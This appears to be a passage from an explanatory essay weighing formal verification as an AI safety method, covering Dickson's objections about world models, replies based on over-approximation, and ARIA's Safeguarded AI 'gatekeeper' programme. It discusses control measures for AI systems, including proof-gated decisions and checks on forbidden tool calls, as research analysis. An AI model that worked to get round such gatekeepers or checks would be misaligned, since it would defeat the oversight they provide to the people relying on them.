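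In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) objects mainly to the world model. Proofs work on complete sets of symbols and rules, and he argues that physics, chemistry and biology don't supply such rules for the situations that matter. Even if they did, a proof would also need accurate enough measurements of the starting conditions. For example, proving that a new molecule is harmless would require a model of the human body and data about the people who might be exposed to the molecule. Dickson also doubts that AI will remove these obstacles soon enough to help.

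Supporters reply that an over-approximation of the system is enough for a sound proof, so the model doesn't have to be complete. A verifier can also prove the result for a whole set of candidate models, as robust shields do with probabilities, so nobody has to be certain which model is right. They add that the alternative is testing, which cannot rule out rare failures or failures in untested conditions.

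I think Dickson is right about the most ambitious uses. An over-approximation that included every possible effect of a molecule would rule out almost all molecules, just as the house in which any door might fail had no safe starting state. Even for two aircraft, whose motion follows a few well-known equations, the first proofs had to assume straight flight and perfect sensors. But his objections are much weaker where engineers can describe the failure states and the relevant physics, as they can for trains and collision avoidance, or where the failure is an event inside a computer, such as a forbidden tool call.

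Even there, Dantas and colleagues found no approach for language-model agents that was sound, complete and scalable, captured what the requirements mean, and left the agents useful.

The largest public test of the proposal is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple set up at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its original plan was to build a "gatekeeper" that lets an AI's decisions through only if they come with a proof or a bound on the risk, and to try it in limited areas such as electricity grids. As of 2026, the programme has funded research on languages for world models and on proof tools, but it has not produced a guarantee for a frontier AI system acting freely in the physical world.
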